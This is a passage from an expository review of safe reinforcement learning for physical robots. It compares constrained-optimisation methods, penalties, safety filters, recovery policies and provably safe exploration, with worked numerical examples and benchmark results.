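From round 12 onwards, the robot takes the fast route in one round out of six, so it meets the limit exactly on average. But each individual policy either breaks the limit or is more cautious than necessary. If the designer stops training after round 18 and keeps the latest policy, the robot will take the fast route forever. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this can happen in general. Their solution is to keep updating λ after training and to give its current value to the policy, so that the robot goes on switching routes.

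The first eight rounds are the worst for a physical robot. At 100 trips per round, it has about 160 collisions in those rounds, while the budget allows 40. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) note in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods allow "error cancellations", in which extra caution in one round makes up for a violation in another. This may be reasonable for battery use, but later caution does not undo an injury to a person. They developed a method that keeps total violations growing more slowly than the number of rounds, even without such cancellations. The robot can still break the limit, but its average violation per round shrinks over time.

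Starting with a large λ makes the early rounds safer. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the robot stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. They also warn that once λ has fallen, the robot may learn a new behaviour that causes harm faster than λ can rise again. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and the harm it caused rose sharply. This is a particular problem for self-directed exploration, because the robot keeps finding new behaviours. DeepMind's simulated arm, for example, moved from lifting cubes to carrying them out of its workspace.

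### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit, including those used early in training. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

1. Its predicted cost is within the budget.
2. It differs only slightly from the current policy, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ.

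CPO predicts the new policy's cost from experience gathered with the old one, so the prediction is reliable only if the two behave similarly. It calculates a new λ from scratch at each update, which avoids the slow rise shown in the table above. If the robot exceeds the cost limit and no small change to the policy would bring it back under, the next update is chosen only to reduce the cost, regardless of the reward.

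The researchers proved that, after an update from a policy within the budget, the expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, up or down, in any state when the new policy chooses the action instead of the old one. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε, so even an ε of 0.01 would allow the cost to exceed the budget by 14. The guarantee is also of little use at the start of training, since a robot with a random first policy may be over budget before the first update.

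In the researchers' simulations, CPO did much better than this worst case and kept the cost close to the limit, while primal-dual training often exceeded it or made the robot too cautious. The researchers also improved CPO by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the robot's chance of soon entering an unsafe state, so that the cost rose before the robot got there.

### Limits met at the end of training but not along the way

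Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *CRAX*. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as walking below a speed limit or reaching a target without touching marked areas, at three levels of difficulty. Each robot trained for 500 million steps, and the budget was 25 per attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the final policy stayed within budget.

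| Method | How it handles cost | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 88 | 38 | 25 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts λ as described above | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts λ and damps the swings | 100 | 50 | 88 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts how much each update can change the policy | 75 | 88 | 88 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty while the robot is over the limit | 62 | 75 | 75 |
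| CRPO | Improves the reward when under the limit and reduces cost when over it | 75 | 62 | 38 |
| PPOSauté | Includes the remaining budget in the state | 38 | 25 | 12 |

The fixed penalty worked almost as well as the best methods on the easy tasks but failed on most of the harder ones. PPOLag stayed within the budget on nearly every task, but this reduced its performance, and it rarely earned the highest reward. Learning from camera images, which many real robots have to do, made it harder to stay within the budget and lowered the reward.

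Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods (PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS) went over budget during training on the easy tasks. When a humanoid had to stay below a speed limit, all four methods were within budget at the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and its humanoid barely learned to walk. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. In two navigation tasks, all four methods went noticeably over budget.

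Even the final policy often exceeds the cost limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. For each task and limit, they compared a fixed λ, chosen after testing 25 values, with two methods that adjust λ automatically. Over the last 5% of training, the average cost was above the limit in 7 of the 16 combinations of task and limit with the fixed λ, in 4 with the standard automatic update, and in 7 with a damped one. Many of these overshoots were small, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25, but individual runs varied a lot. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

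A robot's average cost can also look acceptable when the cost of its worst attempts is not. *Saute RL* (2022) introduced the idea of including the remaining budget in the state, so that the robot can become more careful as the budget runs out. The table gives costs that the paper reports from training a simulated car to reach goals among hazards.

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of attempts | Cost exceeded in 1% of attempts |
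|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Adjusted λ with damping | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the worst outcomes | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The damped method reduced the average cost by almost a third compared with no constraint, but it made the worst 1% of attempts worse. Including the remaining budget nearly eliminated the cost here, but the same idea came second to last in Tomilin and colleagues' comparison and was barely safer than ignoring cost. A method that works well on one task may therefore offer little protection on another.

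Researchers have made the swings smaller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the standard update reacts only to the violations that have built up so far. They added terms for the current violation and for how fast the cost is changing, so that λ can rise before the robot has been over the limit for long. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, this method exceeded the limit less than the standard one in every task where either exceeded it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller and reports up to 74% fewer violations. But *SGPC*, published in November 2026, still describes severe swings near the limit, because λ falls once the robot is safe and the robot then exceeds the limit again in pursuit of reward.

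Violation counts can also leave out the violations that matter most for hardware. *CSPO* (2026) measures how often a method breaks the limit and how quickly it recovers, but counts violations only after the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would exclude the period when the policy is least capable and the robot probably falls most often.

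These benchmarks reward robots for completing tasks, and a curious robot may do worse. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes some violations to cost estimates that are too low. A learner prefers actions with low estimated costs, including some whose costs it has underestimated. Its estimates are likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, which a curious robot seeks out. The paper adds an "intrinsic cost", a penalty based on the robot's memory of past danger, which makes the robot more cautious than its estimates alone would.

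### When a large penalty is enough

A penalty can work as well as a limit if the robot can avoid the harm completely. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, any large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe. Such a penalty makes every action that leads towards unavoidable failure worth less than some action that doesn't.

Suppose the delivery robot has a third route that earns 3 and never leads to a collision. With a weight above 150, the robot always takes this route, since even the slow route is then worth less than 3. Weights of 200 and 2,000 lead to the same policy, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact value. If the only acceptable number of collisions is zero, punishing them heavily enough has the same result as forbidding them.

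However, this result describes the best policy, which the robot has only after it has learned enough. Before that, it may need to collide to discover which routes are dangerous. A very large penalty also increases the risk that it will stop exploring altogether, like the hand that avoided touching the block.

The choice therefore depends on the harm. A penalty suits gradual wear, because a little more wear can be worth a better result. Ramirez and colleagues, who generally favour limits, agree that penalties may be more appropriate for preferences that are not strict requirements. A budget suits harm that is tolerable at a known rate, such as dropped parcels. Neither is enough for irreversible damage, such as a snapped cable, because both usually require the robot to experience the harm at least once.

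### Who decides what counts as harm?

Every method so far relies on a signal that shows when the robot has caused harm. In most research, the designers define this cost signal by hand. Tomilin and colleagues assign a cost to five events: touching hazards, going too fast, rising too high, putting the wrong foot on the ground, and leaving the permitted area. A simulator can measure all of these exactly, but a physical robot needs a sensor for each one and may get false readings.

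The designer also has to think of every harm in advance. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards. The task penalizes the robot for touching a hazard, but the block can pass through hazards without penalty. This simplification is sensible for a benchmark, but if the block stood for a trolley and the hazards for people, a robot could run the trolley into them and still have a perfect safety record.

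Huang and colleagues' penalty has a similar gap. It was designed to prevent blows and counts only increases in force, so it would barely discourage the hand from slowly crushing something. A finger that presses 0.5 newtons harder at each step reaches 20 newtons in two seconds and receives a total penalty of about 0.95, slightly less than for a single 2-newton tap. Holding the force at 20 newtons then adds no penalty. The researchers note that impact is only one aspect of gentleness and suggest adding total force or motor torque to the penalty.

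The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes omitted harms like these from harms that the robot's model underestimates. More data may correct an underestimate, but it won't add a missing harm to the cost. A robot can therefore stay within its budget in every test and still be dangerous.

Some researchers try to get the cost signal from other sources. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) replaces the hand-written cost with one learned from preferences, which could help where people recognise dangerous behaviour but can't write a formula for it. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) keeps the ordinary cost and uses a model that relates images to text to score how well the robot's situation matches a written description of danger. A high average score raises λ. Both approaches might detect harms that a designer left out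 of the formula, but only if those harms resemble something in the preferences or the description.

Leaving a harm off the list is especially risky with a curious robot, which may cause that harm anywhere it explores and, as with the joint stop, earn a reward for it. A robot with a fixed task will usually cause an unlisted harm only if doing so is on the way to its goal.

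## Can a separate safety layer let the robot explore freely?

A safety filter can act before the first accident, whereas a penalty or a budget usually takes effect only after the robot has caused some harm. The filter is separate from the learner. It checks each action the learner proposes, then passes it to the motors, changes it, or hands control to a fallback policy. The learner can then try even random actions, as long as the filter correctly identifies the dangerous ones.

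### Springs that push the robot back

MoBeE, short for Modular Behavioral Environment, was the layer that protected the iCub's cables. It moves the joints as if springs were pulling them towards a target. Frank and colleagues use the equation

M q̈ + C q̇ + K(q − q*) = Σ fᵢ

Here q is the robot's current posture and q* is the target, the only thing the learner chooses. M is mass, K is the stiffness of the springs, and C is damping, which makes the arm settle instead of swinging. The right-hand side is the sum of the protective forces. A computer model of the robot and the table, updated from the joint sensors, surrounds each part with a force field. When two fields overlap, or a joint or cable gets close to its limit, the model adds a force that pushes the robot away. These forces exist only in the calculation, but the motors carry out the resulting movement.

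Once the arm has stopped, the springs balance the protective forces. Suppose a joint has its limit at 90 degrees and a spring stiffness of 1 unit per degree. The protective force starts at 80 degrees and grows by 3 units for each degree beyond that. If the learner sets the target at 90 degrees, the joint settles at the angle q where 90 − q = 3(q − 80), which is 82.5 degrees.

With the same settings, a target of 130 degrees would leave the joint at 92.5 degrees, past its limit. An engineer can prevent this by making the force rise much more steeply near the limit or by restricting the targets. The iCub's learner could choose targets only between 25% and 75% of each joint's range, so the protective forces mainly had to handle collisions and combinations of angles that strained the cables.

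### Barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a firmer rule. It measures the robot's safety margin h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hand is 10 cm above a table and α is 0.2, so the hand may lose at most a fifth of its clearance per step.

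| Step | Clearance before (cm) | Largest move allowed (cm) | Clearance after (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 1.28 | 5.12 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |

The hand can get very close to the table but never reaches it. If the learner's first proposed move is 5 cm down, the filter reduces it to 2 cm. It doesn't change a downward move of 1 cm or any upward move. When several joints move at once, the filter searches for the allowed action closest to the proposed one.

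For a hand that can't stop instantly, the clearance minus the stopping distance is a better margin than clearance alone. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the maximum deceleration. A hand moving at 1 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop. For a walking robot, the margin also has to account for balance, which makes a suitable function much harder to find.

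*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) combined barrier functions with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that the barrier functions also made learning more efficient by guiding exploration. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Emam, Notomista and colleagues used a robust version that allows for errors in the model of the robot.

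### Shields built from rules

A shield applies formal rules to a finite list of states. The engineer marks the forbidden states, then marks every state from which no action can reliably avoid a marked state, and repeats this until nothing is left to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. For example, suppose a cart at full speed needs two squares to stop, and there is a staircase on square 10. Full speed on square 8 is then a marked state, so the shield makes the cart start braking by square 7.

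This protects the robot from every danger the rules describe, as long as the list of states is accurate. But every extra joint multiplies the length of the list, as with the iCub's postures. Filters based on reachability analysis use the same backward reasoning without dividing the world into squares. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that the exact calculation doesn't scale beyond six continuous quantities. Four joints, each with an angle and a speed, already make eight, so engineers train neural networks to approximate the answer and lose the guarantee.

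Simple rules can still work well on a real robot if its choices are simple. In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot chose which of the eight neighbouring squares to enter. A filter rejected blocked squares and diagonal moves between two blocked squares, and replaced each rejected move with the allowed one closest in direction. In ten small arenas with randomly placed obstacles, the robot typically mapped over 95% of the area within 13 moves. Its policy had finished training in simulation, so the experiment tested exploration of new places rather than learning on the hardware.

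### Learning what is dangerous

Nobody can easily write a formula for when a bag of sweets will spill. A safety critic learns to estimate such risks from examples:

risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × expected risk(s′, a′)

Here c is 1 if the action causes harm and 0 otherwise, and γ discounts later harm. If the risk is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and steers the robot back to safety. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) explains that Recovery RL, a 2021 method, works this way. It also describes Leave No Trace, a 2018 method that learns a reset policy at the same time as the task and abandons an attempt when it predicts that the reset policy could not bring the robot back. This directly targets irrecoverable states, but the reset policy is still learning, so its predictions are probably least reliable at the start.

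*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) applied Recovery RL to a task where contact is unavoidable. A robot arm had to push a 30-millimetre peg through a maze 50 millimetres wide without a camera, so it had to feel its way along the walls. The safety critic received only force and torque readings, so it could not memorise where the walls were. The researchers first trained the critic on 40,018 recorded movements, only 185 of which broke the force limit.

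The learner chose both where to move and how stiff the arm should be, from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks a 3-centimetre move, the arm presses with about 9 newtons at the softest setting and about 30 at the stiffest. In simulation, an arm fixed at the softest setting broke the force limit least often, but it got stuck when heavy balls blocked the maze. The arm that could vary its stiffness pushed through them and had the best ratio of successes to violations. After training, it completed 100 simulated attempts without a violation.

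On a real Franka arm, the policy succeeded in four trials out of five. After retraining in simulation with noisy sensor readings, it succeeded in all six trials. In a maze with a different shape, it failed to find the exit but stayed within the force limit, so what it had learned about safety seems to have carried over better than its route-finding.

A recovery policy can also step in late. Zhang and colleagues used a discount of 0.65 and a risk threshold of 0.7. With these settings, an action that is harmless now but certain to cause harm one step later has a risk of 0.65, so the recovery policy would not step in even if the critic estimated the risk accurately. A discount closer to 1 would trigger it earlier.

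### Google's legged robots

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google tested a recovery policy on a real four-legged robot, a 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1, while it was learning. A learner policy set the rhythm of the steps and, in some tasks, where the feet landed, and a conventional controller turned these settings into motor commands. The separate recovery policy was meant to bring the robot to a balanced standstill.

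The researchers defined a "safety trigger set" of states in which the robot was close to falling but could still be saved. For the A1, this included a body height outside 20 to 30 centimetres, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees, and a sideways speed above half a metre per second. The switching rule has three parts:

1. If the robot is in the trigger set, the recovery policy acts.
2. If the recovery policy acted on the previous step, a simplified physical model predicts what would happen under the learner. If the robot would soon re-enter the trigger set, the recovery policy keeps control.
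3. Otherwise, the learner acts.

Without the second part, control can switch rapidly back and forth at the edge of the trigger set. The learner also lost 1 point of reward for every step on which the recovery policy acted.

In simulation with a heavier robot, this method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods it was compared with. The table shows how prediction length affected training on the "catwalk", a walk with the left and right feet close together.

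| Method | Falls | Steps under the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Prediction of 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Prediction of 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking further ahead prevented more than half of the falls and barely changed the reward. Recovery RL intervened far more often, but the robot fell more with it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Recovery RL's safety critic, which had learned from a policy meant to cause as many falls as possible and so estimated the risk of ordinary actions poorly.

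The simulated robot fell in 2.5% of attempts at the catwalk, 7.2% at balancing on two legs, and 9.5% at pacing, a gait in which the legs on the same side move together. The robot wobbled when control switched between policies because pacing differs from the recovery policy's gait, so a takeover can itself create danger.

The results on the real robot were much better:

| Task | Training time | Falls | Time under the recovery policy | Outcome |
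|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 minutes | 0 | Fell from 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy than the normal trot |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at first, then less | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Fell from 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four hops in a row |

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), Google's own summary of the work, reports the count of four falls. Bohlinger and colleagues trained a similar-sized robot without a recovery policy, and it fell more often, but the tasks and controllers were too different for a fair comparison.

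These results are strong evidence that a recovery policy can protect a real robot while it learns, but three details limit what they show about free exploration. The researchers turned off the prediction on the real robot because it took too much computation, so the method's most distinctive feature was not tested on hardware. Instead, the recovery policy kept control for a second each time. The researchers also adjusted the trigger set beforehand, using random actions on the real robot, until the set kept the robot from falling. The two-legged learner, which had already practised in simulation, controlled the robot for less than a third of the time even at the end.

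Widening the trigger set would not have been an easy solution. In the simulated catwalk, widening it by halving the allowed sideways and rolling speeds doubled the use of the recovery policy and cut the reward by more than half. Falls dropped from 335 to 275, but that difference is well within the variation between runs.

### Exploring when mistakes are not allowed

Google's robot learned one task at a time. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) studied a learner that has to reach many different places. They first trained a safety policy in a simulator, where it could practise from any starting position. They then froze that policy and trained a second one to reach randomly chosen goals, with the safety policy ready to take over.

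The switch depends on how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a safe region, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, and on how close the robot might come to failure. For a cart balancing a pole, the safety policy took over when the estimate rose above 70 steps and gave control back when it fell below 30. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

In their worst runs, the cart made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and a simulated drone made 7 in a million. Some runs had none, while a standard learner made hundreds. But the cart reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the standard learner, partly because some goals were near the ends of the track. With both thresholds set to 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals.

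All of the cart's mistakes happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had detected the danger, but too late. Before a typical failure, the networks estimating the risk disagreed strongly, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those situations. The researchers propose using this disagreement to trigger the switch earlier.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) later tested a similar idea on a real Franka arm learning to insert a USB plug. Their safety critic estimates the risk of an action and how uncertain that estimate is. If either is too high, a recovery policy takes over. This policy learned from people who steered the arm away from near-failures. Across simulated and real tests, the method reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with recovery methods that use only the risk estimate. It does not guarantee safety, because the critic and the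 recovery policy both learn from limited data.

This remedy conflicts with curiosity-driven exploration. A reward for ensemble disagreement draws the robot to actions with uncertain outcomes, which are often the same actions the filter blocks because their safety is uncertain. Unless the critic learns about these actions from another source of data, its uncertainty will not fall and the filter will keep blocking them.

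### Filters based on empowerment

Each of these filters needs somebody to define harm. *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) instead proposes discouraging actions that lead to low empowerment, where the robot has little influence over what happens next. A robot that has fallen over or wedged its arm is in this position, so a drop in empowerment might warn of an irrecoverable state without any rules about falls or arms. Rifel plans tests on a pendulum and on a robot that moves objects around forbidden zones, but reports only expected results.

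An empowerment filter could protect the robot itself if its calculation covers several future steps, unlike the one in Mantiuk and colleagues' lava grid. It is less promising for protecting people and objects. An arm that crushes a cup still has full control of its own joints, and an arm that pins a person's hand may gain influence over what happens next. The filter would therefore have to work alongside another that sets explicit limits on contact.

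### Does a filter make the robot learn less?

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce what a robot can achieve. They define a perfect filter as one that blocks an action only if the action would take the robot out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. If the robot trains with this filter and keeps it afterwards, its final policy can perform as well as the best policy that is always safe.

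They also tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by braking, and allowed the action only if the car would stop safely. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five runs on each of two tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as cars trained without a filter. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

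The proof assumes that the reward does not change over time, but most intrinsic rewards do. A curious robot therefore loses the guarantee about its final performance, though it is still guaranteed to be safe because a perfect filter corrects every dangerous action, regardless of why the learner proposed it.

Recovery policies can distort learning in another way. Suppose a robot stumbles, the recovery policy keeps it from falling, and the robot then walks on and earns a reward. If the learning algorithm treats all of these actions as the learner's own, it will adjust the learner's policy as if the learner had prevented the fall. Daneshmand and colleagues correct this by updating that policy only from steps when the learner was in control, while still counting the reward from the whole attempt. In simulation, their robots fell 21 to 255 times less often than with standard training and earned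 at least as much reward. On one four-legged robot, however, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall.

Some designers use the safety filter only during training. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) applies barrier functions during training and also builds them into the reward. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter. This suits a robot that has finished learning, but a robot that continues to explore would have no filter to stop unsafe new behaviour.

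### When the filter is wrong

Even a mathematically correct filter can fail if its information is wrong. Suppose somebody raises the table in the barrier example by 3 cm without updating the model. The hand will touch the table on the sixth step, while the filter still calculates a gap of more than 2 cm. A 3 cm safety margin would prevent this, but it would also keep the hand 3 cm away from the table when the table hasn't been moved.

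Filters that use learned world models can be wrong in less predictable ways. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that kept a real robot from spilling a bag of Skittles. The researchers labelled recorded spills by hand, and the filter learned to recognise actions that would lead to one. The same filter worked with a human operator and with two learned policies. But *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that in unfamiliar situations, a world model can wrongly predict safe outcomes. The filter may then miss even a kind of failure it has learned to recognise, which matters most during exploration.

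A filter also can't respond to a danger that its sensors don't detect. A hot pan and a cold one may look identical to an ordinary camera, so the filter has to let the robot touch both or neither. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that this missing information can lead to unsafe policies. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines the opposite error, in which the filter blocks safe actions. World models compress camera images into a short summary, and a safe and an unsafe situation can have the same summary. If 2 of every 100 actions that look alike to the filter are dangerous, it must block 98 safe actions to prevent those 2. Training the filter alone for longer won't help, because the difference is already missing from the summary.

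Filters can also block what the robot needs to learn. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting a bag. The filter had learned only to separate failures from non-failures, so it could not tell a slightly risky movement from a very risky one until the last moment. The paper recommends training with a safety margin that changes gradually, so that the filter can find a gentler way to lift the bag.

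### Will a curious robot keep testing its filter?

MoBeE's pushes helped draw the iCub back to its limits, and the barrier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner keeps proposing to move the hand down by 5 cm, and its world model predicts the full 5 cm each time. The filter allows only 2, then 1.6, then 1.28 cm. The squared prediction errors are 9, 11.6 and 13.8, compared with perhaps 0.01 for an ordinary movement. Until the model learns how the filter works, the reward rises as the hand gets closer to the table.

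If the filter follows a fixed rule and the learner receives the same measurements, this reward should fade. It could last much longer if the filter depends on something the learner can't observe, if the recovery policy acts partly at random, or if engineers keep updating the filter. The robot could then keep approaching danger to trigger the filter.

Unless the filter is perfect, this does more than waste time, because each attempt is another chance of an accident. If one intervention in 1,000 fails, a robot that triggers 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one failure. If 8.7% fail, as with the simulated robot above, a fall becomes more likely than not after eight interventions.

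Nobody seems to have measured this directly by comparing curious and ordinary learners with the same filter. The closest evidence comes from Calzolari and colleagues, who rewarded simulated robots for discovering new parts of a map. Robots that were also penalized for each intervention generally triggered the filter less often. But the exploration reward was for newly seen squares, not surprise, so an intervention earned no reward in itself.

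There are several possible remedies:

- **Penalise interventions.** *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists fixed penalties and penalties proportional to the size of the correction. A fixed penalty may be smaller than the reward for surprise.
- **Give no intrinsic reward for a blocked action.** Calzolari and colleagues did this in effect, because their penalty replaced the reward for discovery instead of being subtracted from it.
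- **Train the world model on the action that the robot carried out.** If the model receives the corrected command of 2 cm, it correctly predicts a movement of 2 cm, and there is no surprise.
- **Give the learner information about the filter.** The learner policy on Google's robot received a signal when the robot was approaching the trigger set, which makes a takeover easier to predict.
- **Use the same filter during and after training.** *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies this way so that they learn to avoid unnecessary corrections.

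Training the world model on the corrected action seems the best starting point, because it removes the false surprise without anyone having to choose a penalty. This training does not remove curiosity about the table itself, so a robot may still need a penalty for pressing towards it.

Engineers can also detect this problem by recording every intervention that stops an action from reaching the robot, as the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends. As Google's robot learned to walk efficiently, the recovery policy's share of control fell from 20% to almost nothing. If that share stayed level or rose in a curious robot, it would be a warning that the learner was still testing its filter, even if the robot had never fallen.

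## Can a robot seek new knowledge and still be proved safe?

A filter that blocks uncertain actions also stops the robot from finding out whether those actions are safe. But if similar actions have similar results, the robot can learn something about them by testing similar actions already known to be safe. In several methods based on this idea, the robot begins in a region that engineers know to be safe, assumes the worst about everything outside it, and enlarges the region as data arrive. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, such a robot stays safe while it learns, with a probability the designer chooses.

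### Enlarging a safe region test by test

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an early method that looks for the highest-scoring setting while trying never to test one that scores below a threshold h.

SafeOpt's predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting a predicted score and a margin of error. The margin is small near settings the robot has tested and grows with distance from them. Adding and subtracting the margin gives an upper and a lower confidence bound. SafeOpt certifies a new setting x′ if there is a safe setting x for which

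lower bound(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Here L is the most that the score can change per unit of distance.

Suppose a drone's controller has a dial from 0 to 100. Each flight gets a score, and a flight that scores below 0 could end in a crash. The score changes by at most 1 for each unit the dial moves. Engineers know that a dial setting of 20 is safe, and the table shows the search upwards from there.

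| Setting tested | Confidence bounds on its score | Settings certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 to 8 | 26 |
| 26 | 5 to 7 | 31 |
| 31 | 1 to 3 | 32 |
| 31 again, several times | 1.8 to 2.2 | 32.8 |

After the first test, the score at 20 is at least 6, so it can't fall below 0 before 26. Testing 26 then extends the region to 31. At each step, SafeOpt looks at the certified settings that might enlarge the region or turn out to be the best, and tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds. A wide gap means the robot still has a lot to learn there, so SafeOpt explores much as a robot rewarded for ensemble disagreement does, but only inside the region it has certified.

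In this example the score reaches 0 at a setting of 33. If it rises again at 45 and the best setting is 60, SafeOpt will never find 60, because it would have to cross settings it cannot certify as safe. Sui and colleagues therefore prove only that SafeOpt gets close to the best setting it can safely reach, and that with high probability every setting it tests is safe. Their proof requires at least four times as many tests to halve the remaining error.

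The guarantee also depends on L. If the drone's score could really change by 2 per unit, the score at 26 could be as low as −6, and the drone might crash on its second flight.

Drones were among the first robots tuned with SafeOpt. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) started from a controller known to be safe for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and used SafeOpt to search for better ones. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) allowed several separate safety limits and tuned a quadrotor without breaking any of them. One of its experiments found how fast the drone could fly without straying too far from its planned path. But SafeOpt works mainly when there are only a handful of settings to tune, and a neural-network policy has thousands.

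### Getting back again

A drone starts afresh with each test flight, but a robot exploring a building has to start each move where the last one ended. The robot can enter a safe room and then be unable to leave.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. They compare it to skiing, where a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift back up. Under their definition, a policy is safe if a robot recalled at a random moment can get back to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.9.

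They also explain why some simpler definitions fail. Under one, the robot may go anywhere on a list of safe places. But suppose a patch of sand has a 1% chance of trapping a rover each time it crosses. The rover has a 90.4% chance of still being free after ten crossings and an 89.5% chance after eleven. If the required chance is 90%, the rover can cross ten times but not eleven, so safety depends on the whole policy.

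Another definition would require only that a way back exists. Suppose a robot knows that one of two tunnels leads home and the other is a trap, but not which is which. A way back certainly exists, yet the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

A designer might also plan with the robot's average prediction. Suppose a door either always opens from the inside or never does, and the robot considers both equally likely. On average the door opens half the time, so a planner using that average predicts that the robot will get out if it keeps trying. But the door doesn't vary randomly from one try to the next; the robot just doesn't know which kind it is, so it has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

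In general, no known method can quickly determine whether a safe policy exists for a large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Under this condition, the robot sometimes rejects a safe move, but it never accepts a policy that violates the original definition of safety.

The test used a simulated rover and real height maps of a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

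| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover required to have a 0.98 chance of staying safe learned more than twice as much. A rover that planned with the average prediction did as badly as the one with no requirement. Safety and curiosity conflict less than they seem to, at least where a mistake ends the exploration. Relaxing the requirement to 0.70 gave by far the best map, but few operators would accept a 30% risk of losing a rover.

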